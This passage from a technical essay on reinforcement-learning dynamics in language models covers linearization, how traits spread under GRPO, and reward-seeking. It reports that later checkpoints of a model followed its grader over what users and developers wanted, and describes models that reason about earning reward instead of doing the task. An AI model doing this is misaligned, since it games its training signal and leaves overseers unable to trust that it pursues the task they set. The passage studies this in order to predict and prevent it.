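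Cai and colleagues report that the rank-one part evolves almost linearly during training. They regressed each checkpoint's accuracy on the direction $u_1$ and found an average $R^2$ of 0.914. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $u_1$ has thousands of coordinates and far fewer checkpoints to fit, and any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate. Their forecasts are more convincing, because extrapolating from an early part of training cut the training needed by a factor of up to 2.5 and kept more than 96% of the final performance.

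A straight path in weight space doesn't imply that the network's function is linear in the weights. When the earlier two-weight network starts near zero, its weights stay equal and so move along a straight line, but the linear expansion around the start gives a badly wrong final output. The rank of the weight changes doesn't show whether the function is linear either, because rank-one changes in different layers still multiply each other.

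Conversely, a linearized model can follow a curved path. The earlier linear model with weights $w$ and $s$ did so, because $s$ began to move only after $w$ had.

Reinforcement learning's updates are small and follow a nearly straight path. Their small size is the better evidence that the model responds to them almost linearly, but the response curves more in some directions than in others, so one still has to measure the curvature. Cai and colleagues scaled the rank-one update by a factor $\lambda$ and found that accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off, with a peak near $\lambda=0.7$. This result doesn't show whether the response is linear, because accuracy can level off even if the model's scores for each token change linearly. Recording those scores at several values of $\lambda$ would test this directly.

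### Which behaviours reinforcement learning spreads

For alignment, it matters which habits spread along with a skill. Population genetics offers a useful identity, the Price equation. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let one training step change the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. If $\pi$ gives every possible answer some probability, then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}[T]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[T]=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\!\left(\frac{\pi'}{\pi},\,T\right).$$

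The trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it gain probability on average. This holds for any policy and step size, but it requires knowing the updated policy $\pi'$, so it only describes a change after the fact. Forecasting the change requires predicting $\pi'$ from the rewards. For a small gradient step, the change in a trait's frequency is approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the gradients of the trait's frequency and the expected reward. This is the same kind of first-order approximation as the NTK, and the gradients must be recomputed as the policy changes.

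A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a policy that stores a separate probability for each answer and trained it with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits became more common if they happened to accompany good answers and rarer if they accompanied bad ones. A trait that no answer showed could not change in frequency.

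The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this into a forecast for a language model. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of answers, and $\bar A$ is the average advantage of those answers over their group, its log-weight rises by $\kappa\eta\,\pi\bar A$ per batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. If answers with the behaviour earn $g$ more than the rest, its log-odds then rise at the rate

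$$2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

Rare behaviours therefore grow very slowly. In units of $1/(2\kappa\eta g)$, a behaviour takes 13 to reach half of all answers if it starts at 10%, 108 if it starts at 1%, and about 1,000 if it starts at 0.1%. This time is nearly inversely proportional to the behaviour's starting share, whereas in a two-layer linear network the corresponding time grows only logarithmically as the starting value shrinks. An unwanted behaviour could therefore stay almost invisible for most of a run and then spread quickly.

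The developers fitted the constant to a single run, then compared predicted and actual reward gains for several parts of their training. Combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage gave better predictions than frequency alone, and changes in the reward predicted how far training would suppress misbehaviour. This is closer to quantitative transfer than most alignment results. But the formula treats each behaviour separately, so it leaves out what a model learns about one behaviour from rewards for another.

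Such generalization matters for **reward-seeking**, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of pursuing the task for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a toy model of when training would favour reward-seeking. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while reasoning about reward can be useful on all of them and could get 10,000. In the toy model, more diverse training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was initially very unlikely. When initial probability and diversity were both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking became dominant and runs where it did not was almost a straight line.

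The argument holds only if updates transfer between tasks. If reinforcing reward-seeking on programming problems does not make it more common on medical questions, reward-seeking gains no advantage from task diversity. In kernel terms, the gradients that favour reward-seeking must overlap across tasks more than the gradients that favour the local tricks do.

**Trait Selection Decomposition** develops this line of work into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced the framework in December. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Apollo Research tested it on language models in several reinforcement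 learning setups. If such measurements identify the pressure behind a bad trait, developers could change that part of training instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

Evidence on whether real models become reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right if the runs differed in task variety or length, but one run of each model isn't enough to tell which difference matters. One could test the prediction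 by training copies of the same model for the same number of steps on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, and measuring at the start how much a step on one kind changes reward-seeking on the others.
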